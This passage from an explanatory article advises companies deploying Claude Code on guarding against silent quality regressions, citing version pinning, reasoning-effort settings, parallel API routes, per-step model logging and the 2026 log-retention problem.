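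The deployer can reduce its exposure by setting important options itself. Setting the reasoning effort to high would have avoided the first change, although some subscription plans for Anthropic's other apps did not offer that choice. The deployer can also stay on a version that has passed its tests. This protects against new faults in the application, but not against faults on the provider's servers, such as the misrouting of 2025. It can also prolong existing faults. Anyone who had stayed on the version in use on 27 January 2026 would have kept a bug that Anthropic removed the next day. The deployer should therefore stay on an old version only temporarily and set a date for testing the next one.

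Running the same tasks through two routes to a model helps locate a fault. The API was unaffected in 2026, so a company that ran its tasks through Claude Code and the API might have seen results get worse only in Claude Code. It could then have moved urgent work to the API. If the fault had been in the model's servers, the company would have needed to move that work to another provider's model that had already passed the same tests.

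Automated work needs extra checks because no developer is watching each answer. InfoQ quotes one user who warned that a drop in quality can stay hidden until "3 tasks downstream". Other users found that Claude Code passed some work to a smaller, cheaper model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. The company should record which model handled each step and test the code before the next step uses it.

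The deployer's agreement should require notice of changes to models, prompts, default settings and data handling, and of any known decline in quality. A customer that can't get these terms can still keep its own records. The person who wrote the AMD analysis said on Hacker News that Claude Code deleted session logs after 20 days by default. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, a user with that setting would have had no logs from before 18 March. The decline had begun two weeks before that date, so the user would have had no normal sessions to compare with.
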